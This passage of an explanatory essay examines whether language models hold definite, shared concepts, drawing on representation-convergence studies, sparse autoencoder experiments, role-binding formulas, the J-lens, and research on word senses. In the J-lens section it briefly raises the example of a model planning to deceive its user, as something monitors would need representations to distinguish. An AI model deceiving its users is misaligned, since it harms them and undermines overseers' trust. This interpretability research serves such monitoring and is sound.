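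In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the fall in overlap is at least partly an effect of scale. The ten nearest items are about one per cent of a set of 1,024, but less than one in a million of a set of 15 million. The larger test is therefore a test of much finer distinctions, and a low score on it doesn't cancel the agreement seen in the smaller one. But it is evidence against the claim that the models share a complete representation, since identical representations would agree at every scale.

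Measures that compare the whole arrangement at once are also disputed. The most common, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes each model's table of similarities between all pairs of items and measures how well the two tables match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that CKA gives unrelated models a score above zero, and that this chance score rises as vectors get longer. Some of the models they tested had eight times as many numbers in each vector as there were items. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and a deeper model has more pairs to choose from. Both effects can make larger models appear to converge when their representations are no more alike.

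To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer went with the right pictures, and recorded the scores that resulted. They took a high value from these scores, τ, as the new zero:

corrected score = (raw score − τ) / (1 − τ)

For example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17 if τ is 0.4. Negative results count as zero. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The paper therefore proposes a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

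Shi and colleagues dispute this as well, arguing that the correction can remove a real trend when it is applied to the best match among many layers. In one family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85, a drop they could predict from features of each model on its own. When they instead compared fixed layers, either the middle or the final one, the corrected scores kept the direction of the original trend. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

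These measures are not equally strict. Two models that agree on every distance must also agree on the order of the distances, and therefore on which items are neighbours, but the reverse doesn't follow. In a simplified model, Shi and colleagues prove that two learners with different training objectives can agree on the order of all distances and still differ in the distances themselves. In another simplified model, the training procedure selects a transformation that the output step then undoes, much as in the example with (1, 2) and (3, 1). The choice of transformation determines whether separate runs agree on distances. Tests on these simplified models confirmed the main predictions, but several of these predictions failed on trained networks that don't meet the theorems' assumptions.

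The evidence that models share broad categories is fairly strong, but it would not establish a Platonic reality even if the remaining disputes were resolved in Huh's favor. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to that inference, arguing that without a better account of what determines a representation's content, researchers risk mistaking a spurious correlation for real representation. People also wrote the captions to describe the pictures, so both models learn from material that human categories have already shaped. Their agreement could reflect the world, those categories, or both.

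### Agreement on things nobody recognises

If models converged only because people's categories had shaped their data, we might expect them to share mainly the connections that people recognise. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for connections that people don't recognise in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's representations as sums of a few features from a large learned list. Another language model then described each feature in words.

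Gong and colleagues searched for pairs of features that had dissimilar descriptions but whose directions overlapped in both models. One such combination linked places with data types in programming languages. They asked two language models to judge 459,229 of these shared pairs, and at least one judge found a plausible connection in only 27.7 per cent of them. In a separate test, a judge had to choose which of two pairs was more closely related: an overlapping pair or one with equally dissimilar descriptions but much less overlap. It chose the overlapping pair 64.3 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

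Some of these connections may reflect real patterns in text. For example, neither judge saw a link between Beethoven and expressions of frustration, but Gong and colleagues suggest that writers often mention his deafness and suffering. If so, two models could share a real pattern that matches no category a person would name.

The figure of 459,229 is less impressive than it looks, because each list has 32,768 features, which makes more than 500 million possible pairs in a single layer, and the paper's main text doesn't estimate how many matches would occur by chance. The features also depend partly on how the second network happened to train. The study gives some reason to doubt that overlaps between unrelated features are purely accidental, but it doesn't establish that the two models share hundreds of thousands of strange concepts.

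### Is similarity enough?

Long before anyone could compare language models, philosophers were arguing about how alike two networks of beliefs must be to share a concept. In *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued against meaning holism, the view that a concept's content depends on its connections to everything else a thinker believes. If holism were true, they said, any difference in belief would change every concept. No two people believe exactly the same things, so no two people would share any concept. They could not disagree about whether an olive is a fruit, because they would mean different things by "olive" and "fruit".

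The similarity between "cat" and "dog" differed slightly across the word2vec runs. If a concept depends on its exact position relative to every other concept in the space, as strict holism holds, those differences alone would mean that no two runs share the concept of a cat, or any other concept.

Paul Churchland, who thought of concepts as positions in a space of neural activity, replied that people can understand each other if their concepts have similar positions, even if the concepts aren't identical. Fodor and Lepore objected that we can compare positions in two spaces only if the axes are the same, and asked what would make an axis in one brain the same as an axis in another. Churchland's appeal to similarity therefore still seemed to require an account of sameness for the axes.

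In *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000), Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell compared networks by the distances between their representations, which avoided the need to match up their axes. They trained small networks to sort colours, using different input encodings and different numbers of internal units. For each network, they measured the distance between its representations of every pair of colours, and then correlated one network's distances with another's. The correlations were generally high. CKA and neighbour overlap are based on the same idea as this method.

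This is a good answer to the objection about axes, but a critic can still object that the experimenter helped by telling the method which points in the two networks correspond. Jha and colleagues (2025) partly answer this second objection in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They trained a translator to turn one model's vectors for pieces of text into another's, without telling it which vectors came from the same text. The translator was trained to produce vectors that resembled the second model's and could be translated back into the originals. Its translations came close to the vectors that the second model gave the same texts. This can succeed only if the two models' vector spaces have similar shapes, though Koepke and colleagues caution that much of the work on unsupervised matching comes from restricted settings.

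The shape must also be irregular enough to match in only one way. A perfect ring of twelve months fits onto another in 24 ways (twelve rotations, each with or without a reflection), so its shape alone can't identify January. The months' relations to other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are needed to tell January from July. This gives some support to holism, which holds that a concept's meaning depends on the wider network.

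It is much less clear which similarities should count. The two versions of the model with passages A, B and C make identical predictions but have different nearest neighbours. They differ by Laakso and Cottrell's measure but are the same by one that ignores linear transformations. Someone who thinks concepts are abilities has a reason to prefer the second measure, because the two versions can do exactly the same things, while someone who thinks concepts are representations may prefer the first. Measuring the vectors further would not settle this, so whether the two versions share a concept may be indeterminate unless we say what a concept is.

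Similarity also differs from sameness in that A can be similar to B, and B to C, without A being similar to C. If the distances in model A correlate at 0.9 with those in model B, and B's correlate at 0.9 with C's, the correlation between A and C can be as low as 0.62. Any rule that counts two models as having the same concepts when their correlation is above some level could therefore count A and B as the same, and B and C as the same, but not A and C.

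Similar concepts are not strictly the same concept, but similarity is enough for much of what Fodor and Lepore wanted shared concepts to explain. Two people whose concepts of fruit differ slightly can still have a real disagreement about olives, and a psychologist can still make useful generalisations about both of them. Churchland's reply works well for these purposes, but accepting it means giving up the idea that everyone shares exactly the same category.

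On Fodor's theory, two runs of word2vec could share exactly the same concept of a cat, however much its neighbours differed between them, as long as each run's vector for "cat" had the right connection to cats. Comparing the runs can't show whether either has that connection.

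## Does one trained model contain one definite set of concepts?

Two training runs can end up with different features by chance. But chance can't explain why two researchers studying the same trained network list different concepts, because every weight has a definite value that both can read. One of them may have made a mistake, or the network may have no single correct list.

Suppose a point in a plane has coordinates (0.6, 0.8), with one axis for "animal" and the other for "large", so we could describe it as 0.6 animal and 0.8 large. If we turn the axes by 30 degrees, the same point has coordinates (0.92, 0.39), because 0.6 × 0.866 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.92 and 0.8 × 0.866 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.39. Each new axis mixes animal with large in a way that English has no word for. But nothing about the point makes either pair of axes more correct, and the same is true of a point with thousands of coordinates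 inside a language model.

A reason to choose one pair of axes must therefore come from somewhere else. The other points may fall into a pattern that one pair describes more simply. Or a later part of the network may switch on whenever the "animal" coordinate passes 0.5, in which case that axis matters to what the model does.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Gong and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for odd connections in two small models. SAEs rely on the pattern of the points. Suppose the points from thousands of passages all lie along two lines. Axes along those lines describe each point with one non-zero number, while other axes usually need two. A description with few non-zero numbers is sparse, and researchers hope that the sparsest description of a model's representations will consist of the features the model really uses.

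The method also assumes that a model has many more features than dimensions, each with its own direction, and that only a few are active at a time. This is known as the superposition hypothesis. An SAE turns a representation **h** into a list of activations **z**, one per feature, and then rebuilds the representation from the list:

**z** = σ(**W**₁**h** + **b**₁)

**ĥ** = **W**₂**z** + **b**₂

The first line is the encoder, which computes how strongly each feature responds (its activation). The function σ sets most activations to zero, and a popular design called TopK keeps only the *k* largest. The second line is the decoder. Each column of **W**₂ is the direction of one feature, and **ĥ** is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its activation, plus a constant. Training starts from random weights and reduces the squared distance between **h** and **ĥ**. Older designs have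 no fixed *k* and instead penalize the sum of the activations.

Suppose an SAE for the plane has three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the point (0.6, 0.8) from the first two, with activations that add up to 1.4, or from the third alone, with an activation of 1. The penalty is lower when it uses the third alone. But whether the SAE has a feature in that direction depends on how many points lie there and how many features the researcher allowed.

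If the features an SAE finds are the model's own, they should not depend on arbitrary details of the search. One such detail is the SAE's random starting weights, which have nothing to do with the model.

### The same network with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They trained the first pair, with about 32,000 features each, on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

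The features of an SAE come in no particular order, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard procedure, to match each feature in one SAE with its own partner in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold is far above chance, because two random vectors with 768 numbers, the length used in Pythia 160M, typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. But it is still fairly loose, since it allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees.

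Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Pythia with different random seeds shared only 42 per cent of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, and about 35 per cent of the features in each of the nine had no match in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

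To check whether the unshared features were meaningful, the researchers had a language model describe each feature in words, then tested how well the description predicted which passages would activate it. Shared features scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. For example, one unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to single characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have learned about the first feature.

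Longer training increased the overlap, but longer lists of features reduced it. Earlier researchers had found an overlap of more than 90 per cent in GPT-2, using shorter lists and the older penalty design. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with that design. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up a model's representations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

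### Different divisions of the same space

A feature found by one sparse autoencoder (SAE) may not reappear in a second one trained with a different random seed, either because the second SAE missed something or because it described the same thing with different axes. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that different axes account for much of this seed dependence.

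One study trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features each, and counted how often each feature appeared in the other 95. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. These features look much more stable than those Paulo and Belrose found, but the model and the number of features per SAE were different, and this study required features to match only in the decoder.

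The SAE also relied more on the stable features. The researchers switched off a set of stable features and, separately, four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features barely affected how well the SAE rebuilt GPT-2's representations, and GPT-2's predictions got only slightly worse when the rebuilt representations replaced the originals. Removing the stable features did far more damage on both measures. The unstable features often responded to spelling or punctuation, and the word "substring" appeared in 38.9 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11.3 per cent for stable features.

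Although the unstable features rarely reappeared individually, together they occupied a similar part of the space in every run. The main directions among the unstable features of one SAE also accounted well for those of another. This could happen if, for example, the points lay evenly around a circle, as the months roughly do, and an SAE had four features to describe them. Features pointing north, east, south and west would describe the points as well as features pointing north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west, so which set the SAE learned would depend on the seed.

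Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data. They made 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs partly recovered the plane itself.

This is a good argument against the view that seed dependence makes SAE features arbitrary. But the shared region in GPT-2 constrains the unstable features much less than a plane would, because they spread over the equivalent of about 60 per cent of the model's 768 dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way.

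The artificial data also show that a feature can be unstable without being indeterminate. The researchers had put exactly 20 features in the plane, but the SAEs failed to identify them. In a real model, it is less clear what would make one set of directions in the plane the right one. If the rest of the network responds to all the directions in the same way, there may be no right set for the SAEs to find.

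More training doesn't remove the problem, as the unstable share levelled off at around 8 per cent with up to 10 billion tokens. The older penalty design reduced it to 0.3 per cent, but at comparable sparsity it rebuilt the representations less accurately, explaining about 83 per cent of their variation, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. How definite a model's features look therefore depends partly on the method used to find them.

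### Splitting and absorption

The number of features in an SAE also affects which ones it finds. A single feature in a small SAE may become several more specific ones in a larger SAE, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a feature for furniture might be replaced by separate features for sofas, tables and lamps. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues argued from such evidence that SAE features are not basic units. Training a second SAE on the features of the first can also break them into more specific parts, so it is hard to say where the splitting should stop.

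Splitting is a weak objection to fixed categories. WordNet lists both "furniture" and "sofa", and both can be real categories. A defender can say that SAEs of different sizes pick up different levels of the same hierarchy. Splitting is a better objection to the idea that a model has one flat list of concepts with a definite number of entries.

Absorption is more awkward because it can give a feature the wrong boundary. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words that start with the letter L. When an SAE has a separate feature for "lion", it can add the "starts with L" direction to that feature and leave the general one off. This rebuilds the representation just as well with one fewer active feature, so training favours it. The general feature then responds to "lamp" and "ladder" but not to "lion".

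"Starts with L" is a sharply defined category, so an SAE feature that fires on words starting with L except "lion" doesn't give us good reason to think the model's own concept excludes "lion". The exception comes from the SAE's training, which favors short descriptions. An irregular boundary in an SAE feature is therefore weak evidence that the model's own category is irregular. However, absorption probably isn't the main cause of seed dependence. Paulo and Belrose point out that longer training tends to increase absorption, but it also increased agreement between their seeds.

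### Shapes that appear without training

If a method finds concepts where there can't be any, its results on trained models need rechecking. One example concerns simplexes, the family of shapes that includes the triangle and the tetrahedron. Kiho Park and colleagues reported that in Google's Gemma 2B, the vectors for different kinds of animal form the corners of a simplex. They also found that hierarchy appears as right angles. For instance, the direction for "animal" is perpendicular to the step from "animal" to "mammal". Before measuring, they applied a whitening transformation, which removes correlations between the coordinates and gives the vocabulary's vectors the same spread in every direction.

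Critics then ran the same code on invented categories, each containing about a hundred unrelated objects, and found the same simplexes and right angles. They found both patterns again for animals after replacing the trained vectors with random ones. "Joy" and "sadness" were also roughly perpendicular, though one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

The simplexes are unsurprising, because any three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and any four form a tetrahedron unless they lie in a plane. Random points in a space with 2,048 dimensions practically never do either. The right angles are nearly automatic too, because two random vectors in that space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, and whitening pushes a model's vectors towards right angles as well.

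Suppose "walrus", "Tuesday" and "carburetor" have perpendicular vectors of length 1, and we use their average as the vector for an invented category. The dot product of the average with "walrus" is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. Its dot product with the step from the average to "walrus" is therefore 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, so the average and the step are at right angles even though the category is meaningless.

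These controls remove one piece of evidence for definite categories, but they aren't evidence against them. A more demanding test would be to compute a direction from some animals and check whether it also picks out other animals. An invented category could not pass this test, because "walrus" and "Tuesday" give no clue that "carburetor" belongs with them.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) builds categories out of attributes instead. Each attribute, such as "can fly" or "hunts", has a direction and a threshold, and a concept is the region where all its attributes pass their thresholds. Birds of prey, for example, lie where "can fly" and "hunts" overlap. Xiong proves that such directions always produce a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a narrowest concept that covers both and a broadest one that falls under both.

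But the proof works for any directions and thresholds, including random ones, so only the match with real categories can be evidence about language models. Xiong reports that the embeddings match categories from WordNet. WordNet doesn't list attributes, though, so the attributes and the judgments of which objects had them came from another language model, GPT-4o. A good match may partly reflect agreement between two language models.

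### Features in untrained networks

SAEs failed a similar control in 2025, when Thomas Heap and colleagues trained them on transformers with random weights and automatic methods still found plausible descriptions for the features. A likely reason is that even an untrained model gives every occurrence of "Tuesday" the same starting vector, so a feature can respond reliably to "Tuesday" without the model having learned anything. A feature with a good description may therefore reflect only the input text.

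Gerasimov and colleagues partly answer this. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, using the same settings as before. Most features no longer reappeared from one seed to the next, though their descriptions could still score highly. Only the trained model had a large share of stable features. Stability across seeds can therefore distinguish a trained model from a random one when description scores can't.

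Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed all the decoder directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so chance largely determined which passages activated each feature. In a third, the decoder directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. On standard tests with Gemma 2 2B, these restricted SAEs did nearly as well as fully trained ones.

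| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the rebuilt representations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of the features' descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's behaviour by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Each of these SAEs has 73,728 features, so even if their directions are random, there are many to choose from. The third version may also help explain seed dependence. If features can work well while staying within 37 degrees of a random start, different seeds will leave many of them pointing in different directions. The stable half of the features that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2 can't have stayed that close to their random starts, because random starts would almost never match so often.

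Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but the features they recovered were mainly the most common ones. So an SAE can describe a model's representations fairly well and still miss most of the features behind them, even when a definite list of features exists.

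### Which word plays which part

The evidence for definite structure is stronger when researchers use that structure to predict what a model will do. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) examines how models keep track of word order. Adding up word vectors loses that order, yet language models can tell "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

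Their hypothesis is that models combine each word with a role, such as subject or object. Each word and each role has a vector, and multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a table called a tensor product. The representation of the sentence is the sum of these tables. For example, suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1). If we leave out the verb, the table for "cats chase dogs" has the columns (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the table for "dogs chase cats" has the same columns in reverse order. Adding the word vectors alone would give (4, 3) for both sentences. In a real network, a linear transformation would scramble the columns, so the pattern wouldn't be visible in the raw numbers.

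To test this, McCoy and colleagues trained a formula of this kind to imitate a network's representations, replaced the originals with the imitations, and checked whether the output stayed the same. They began with small networks that reversed lists of letters. In each of ten networks trained from different random starts, a formula whose roles counted positions from both ends of the list preserved at least 99.98 per cent of the answers. A formula with no roles did badly, as expected, because reversing a list depends on its order. The formula with no roles worked well for networks that learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant.

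They then analysed how seven large language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, represent the full stop at the end of a sentence. A separate network could recover simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet" from these representations without error, and it did equally well with the formula's imitations of them.

A harder test used GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and three kinds of grammatical change. The researchers replaced the model's representations of the problem at every layer, and on average its accuracy never fell by more than 2.36 percentage points. They also edited its representations of sentences. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the formula's vector for "polite" describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. GPT-OSS then usually answered as if the sentence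 were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was 90.3 per cent.

McCoy and colleagues tested whether the models store "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as two unrelated units. They withheld certain combinations of word and role while training the formula, then tested it on them. If the combinations were unrelated units, the formula could place each unfamiliar word only by chance, which with three such words gives a one in six chance of getting them all right. It generally did much better, with arithmetic in GPT-OSS the main exception. The formula failed on test networks built to store each combination separately, so the method doesn't find systematic structure everywhere.

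This is much better evidence than a triangle of animal vectors. It also answers part of Fodor's challenge, since these representations depend on their parts and on how the parts fit together, though nobody built symbols into the network. Fodor held that a network could have such representations only by implementing a system of symbols. McCoy and colleagues think that networks implement one only approximately, partly because their reading network recovered complicated sentences from GPT-OSS's real representations 71 per cent of the time, but from the formula's tidier imitations 96 per cent. Part of this gain may arise because the formula takes its words and roles directly from the sentence, and so can put back information that the model had lost.

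The results still don't give a unique list of concepts. The researchers proposed the roles themselves and didn't try to find the simplest set that worked. If a network recorded only positions counted from the left, a formula using positions counted from both ends would also imitate it perfectly. Several other mathematical schemes for joining words to roles are special cases of the same formula, so a successful imitation doesn't show which scheme the network uses.

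A successful edit shows that the model uses a direction, but it doesn't show that the direction belongs to the only correct set of axes. Moving a point by 1 along the original "animal" axis is the same as moving it by 0.87 along one of the turned axes and −0.5 along the other. SAEs with random parts supported edits about as well as fully trained ones.

### Words that a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts a model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. To find these directions, they calculated how much small changes to the model's representations would raise or lower each token's score, at that point or later in the text, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. The averaging is meant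 to separate a general readiness to say a word, such as "halfway", from whatever makes that word likely in one particular passage.

The lens often shows words that are in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to count to five and introspect, it only counted, but "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens along the way. When the researchers suppressed the part of the representations that the lens reads, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. They compare this part to the global workspace, which some neuroscientists believe makes a small part of the brain's activity available for speech and deliberate thought.

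This suggests that some of a model's concepts have a definite function. But the list of possible concepts comes from the vocabulary, which designers chose before training, so a concept that takes several tokens to express has no direction of its own in the basic version. There are also more token directions than dimensions, so a representation can be broken down into them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and limit the choice by allowing only a small number of active directions, though they describe the exact number as somewhat arbitrary.

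Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) report in *A Bag of Concepts?* that this part of the representations accounts for only 6 to 7 per cent of their variation. They asked whether it also records who does what to whom. "The model plans to deceive the user" and "the user plans to deceive the model" involve the same concepts, so a list of active words can't distinguish them. The difference would matter a great deal to anyone monitoring the model.

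In three open models, simple probes could tell almost perfectly from the full representations who was acting and who was being acted on. The probes did worse with only the part of the representations that the J-lens covers than with a random subspace of the same size. Removing the ten most active lens directions specifically damaged the handling of roles in only one of the three models, a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. That model was trained to follow instructions, and Dawlah and colleagues can't separate the effect of this training from the effect of the model's size.

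McCoy and colleagues had found words joined to roles in a version of the same Gemma model. Their result is compatible with the J-lens result because the two concern different parts of the representations. But listing Gemma's concepts with the J-lens would produce mostly separate words, while using the word-and-role formula would produce words tied to their places in a sentence.

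## Does a word keep one meaning inside a model?

A list of the words Gemma is ready to output treats each word as one concept, but "bank" can mean the side of a river or a place to keep savings. Linguists call this homonymy, where one spelling has two unrelated meanings. In polysemy, the meanings are related, as when "newspaper" means either an object that someone reads or the company that prints it. Context can also adjust a meaning without replacing it, which linguists call modulation. For example, people cut grass with a mower and cake with a knife, but "cut" seems to mean much the same thing both times. *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous* (Trott and Bergen, 2023) cites an estimate that about 7 per cent of English words are homonyms and about 84 per cent are polysemous, so few words have only one sense.

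### From one embedding to many representations

Attention gives the same token different representations in different contexts. At each layer, the model compares a token with itself and its neighbours, gives each a weight, and adds the weighted average of their vectors to the token's own.

Suppose a model represents each token with two numbers, one for money and one for water. "Bank" is (1, 1), "savings" is (2, 0) and "river" is (0, 2). To update "bank", the model computes its dot product with itself and with the other word, then turns the results into weights that add up to 1. In "river bank", both dot products are 2, so each word gets half the weight. The average of the two vectors is (0.5, 1.5), and adding this to "bank" gives (1.5, 2.5). In "savings bank", the same steps give (2.5, 1.5). The two vectors for "bank" were identical at first, but their cosine similarity is now 0.88. A second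 layer that works the same way lowers it to 0.53. Real models also multiply the vectors by learned tables before comparing and averaging them, and do further calculations between these steps.

In chatbots, attention draws only on earlier text, not on what comes next. The representation at "bank" in "the bank of the river" therefore can't reflect "river", and only later tokens can combine the two. For this reason, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which tracked how Pythia models learn to separate senses, used only phrases like "marinated lamb", where the clarifying word comes first. BERT, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in missing words, uses the text on both sides of a word.

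A model gives "bank" slightly different vectors even in two sentences about loans, so a new vector doesn't always signal a new meaning. If senses are real units, they should involve more than the distance between a word's vectors.

### Senses made for a purpose

Dictionary writers must divide words into senses, but some doubt that those senses exist. The title of Kilgarriff (2008), *I don't believe in word senses*, comes from a remark that Sue Atkins, an experienced dictionary editor, made at a workshop in 1994. The essay first appeared in 1997, when programmers were treating dictionary senses as the right answers for their software.

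Kilgarriff considered a standard test for whether a word has two senses. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" can mean that both brought a fish or that both brought a weapon, but not that they brought one of each, so "pike" has two senses. "Tom raised his hand and so did Dick" is true even if one raised his left and the other his right, so "hand" doesn't have a separate sense for each.

The test matches clear intuitions but seldom settles unclear ones. Kilgarriff took his hard cases from words that four learners' dictionaries had divided into senses differently. One was "beans", which can mean the plants or the food. It is hard to say whether "Ellen bought some beans, and so did Harry" can mean that she bought plants and he bought food.

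"The newspaper costs 25p and sacked all its staff" sounds wrong, which suggests that "newspaper" has two senses. But Trott and Bergen cite "I'm enjoying this book but I wish it had larger print", which sounds fine even though "book" refers to both the text and the printed object. People can judge a sentence only after interpreting it, so the newspaper sentence may sound odd because of how they interpret it, not because the word has two separate entries in the mind.

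Kilgarriff concluded that the basic facts are individual uses of a word, and that senses exist only when someone groups those uses for a purpose. For example, a translator into French has to divide the uses of "know" between *savoir* and *connaître*, while someone writing a dictionary for English schoolchildren may not need to. If so, there is no reason to expect one list of senses to suit every program.

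This claim of indeterminacy is more convincing for "beans" than for "bank". A spelling checker can ignore the difference between a river bank and a savings bank, but it is hard to think of a purpose that would divide the uses of "bank" very differently. If nearly every purpose leads to the same boundary, the boundary doesn't depend much on the purpose.

The computational linguist Katrin Erk proposed a graded account of word meaning. In 2009, she and her colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how well each WordNet sense of a word fitted a sentence, instead of choosing one sense. The raters often gave high ratings to several senses for the same sentence. This counts against the idea that each use of a word has exactly one sense. It doesn't prove that senses have no boundaries, because people also rate some even numbers as better examples than others, although the category has an exact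 boundary.

### What reaction times add

Sean Trott and Benjamin Bergen investigated whether people store separate senses of a word. One possibility is that the mind contains something like a dictionary, with an entry for each sense. Another is that it contains only a continuous space of uses, and a "sense" is just a name for a cluster of nearby uses. They also proposed a hybrid, in which sense categories distort a continuous space by pulling uses of the same sense together and pushing different senses apart.

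*RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021) collected people's ratings of how related an ambiguous word's meanings were in two sentences, covering 112 words and 672 sentence pairs. The researchers then measured the cosine distance between BERT's representations of the word in each pair. Larger distances went with lower ratings, but this correlation (−0.58) was weaker than the one between one person's ratings and other people's (0.79). BERT systematically underestimated how similar people found two uses of the same sense and overestimated how similar they found unrelated meanings.

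Ratings may reflect what people know about dictionaries, so the 2023 study also measured how quickly people responded. Participants read sentences one at a time and pressed a key to show whether each made sense. "They liked the marinated lamb" might be followed by "They liked the friendly lamb", which uses a different sense of "lamb", or by a sentence about roasted lamb, which uses the same sense. The study used 104 of the words and relied on two dictionaries to decide which uses counted as different senses. Other pairs contained nonsense, so that participants couldn't answer yes every time.

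In the first experiment, 180 students had more trouble with the second sentence when the word's sense changed. Correct answers took an average of 1,159 milliseconds, compared with 1,068 when the sense stayed the same, and accuracy fell from 89.3 to 79.9 per cent. The effect of the boundary between senses remained after Trott and Bergen controlled for BERT's distances, which counts against a purely continuous space.

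But larger distances also slowed people down, even after allowing for the boundary and even when both uses had the same sense. We wouldn't expect this if senses were stored as separate entries, as in a dictionary. Distance had no detectable effect on accuracy. A second experiment with 187 people showed the same pattern. Neither experiment found that crossing between unrelated meanings was harder than crossing between related senses, once distance was taken into account.

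Trott and Bergen conclude that human word meaning is both categorical and continuous. Their results challenge the strongest version of Kilgarriff's view, because boundaries that dictionary editors drew predicted the reactions of people who weren't consulting a dictionary. However, the materials favoured clear cases. The researchers left out three words, including "magazine", because neither dictionary separated the intended senses. So the experiments support a boundary between the animal and meat senses of "lamb", but they don't show that every dictionary boundary exists in the mind.

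It is less clear what BERT was missing. Trott and Bergen used dictionary senses to adjust BERT's distances, subtracting 0.4 for each same-sense pair and adding 0.4 for each different-sense pair. This raised the correlation with people's ratings from 0.58 to 0.76, whereas the best adjustment based only on BERT's distances reached 0.62. They infer that sense boundaries require information beyond the statistics of text, at least those that models like BERT capture.

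That inference may be too strong, because all these adjustments started from a single cosine for each pair, and two models can make identical predictions while having quite different cosines. Another measure of the same vectors might show boundaries that the cosine doesn't show. Trott and Bergen also acknowledge that later models might do better, although a larger version of BERT predicted the ratings better but the reaction times worse.

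Adding sensory information did not remove the need for categories, at least in the form tested in *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms* (2022). The study measured how strongly people associated each use of a word with the senses and with actions, since text may lack what people see, hear and do. These measures added some information that BERT's distances lacked, but the dictionary boundary remained by far the best predictor of how related two uses seemed.

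### Newer models and old lists

Newer language models are good at choosing a word's sense from a list. According to *Inspicio* (2026), a paper on historical languages, Meconi and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models such as GPT-4o came close to specialised systems but remained behind expert human annotators. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) says the same study found that the leading models matched the specialised systems and handled unfamiliar subjects better. It also cites a 2026 overview by Roberto Navigli that reports persistent failures on rare senses. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the gap between models and experts may have narrowed since.

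These results are only indirect evidence of whether senses exist as units inside a model. Choosing the right entry from a list shows that a model can apply a division an editor has already made. Someone with no settled view on whether "beans" has two senses could still choose correctly by reading the definitions. A more relevant task is to find a word's senses without a list, which is still an unsolved problem according to *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026). On Kilgarriff's view, the task is hard partly because it has no single right answer unless someone specifies a purpose.

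### Putting apples on a grid

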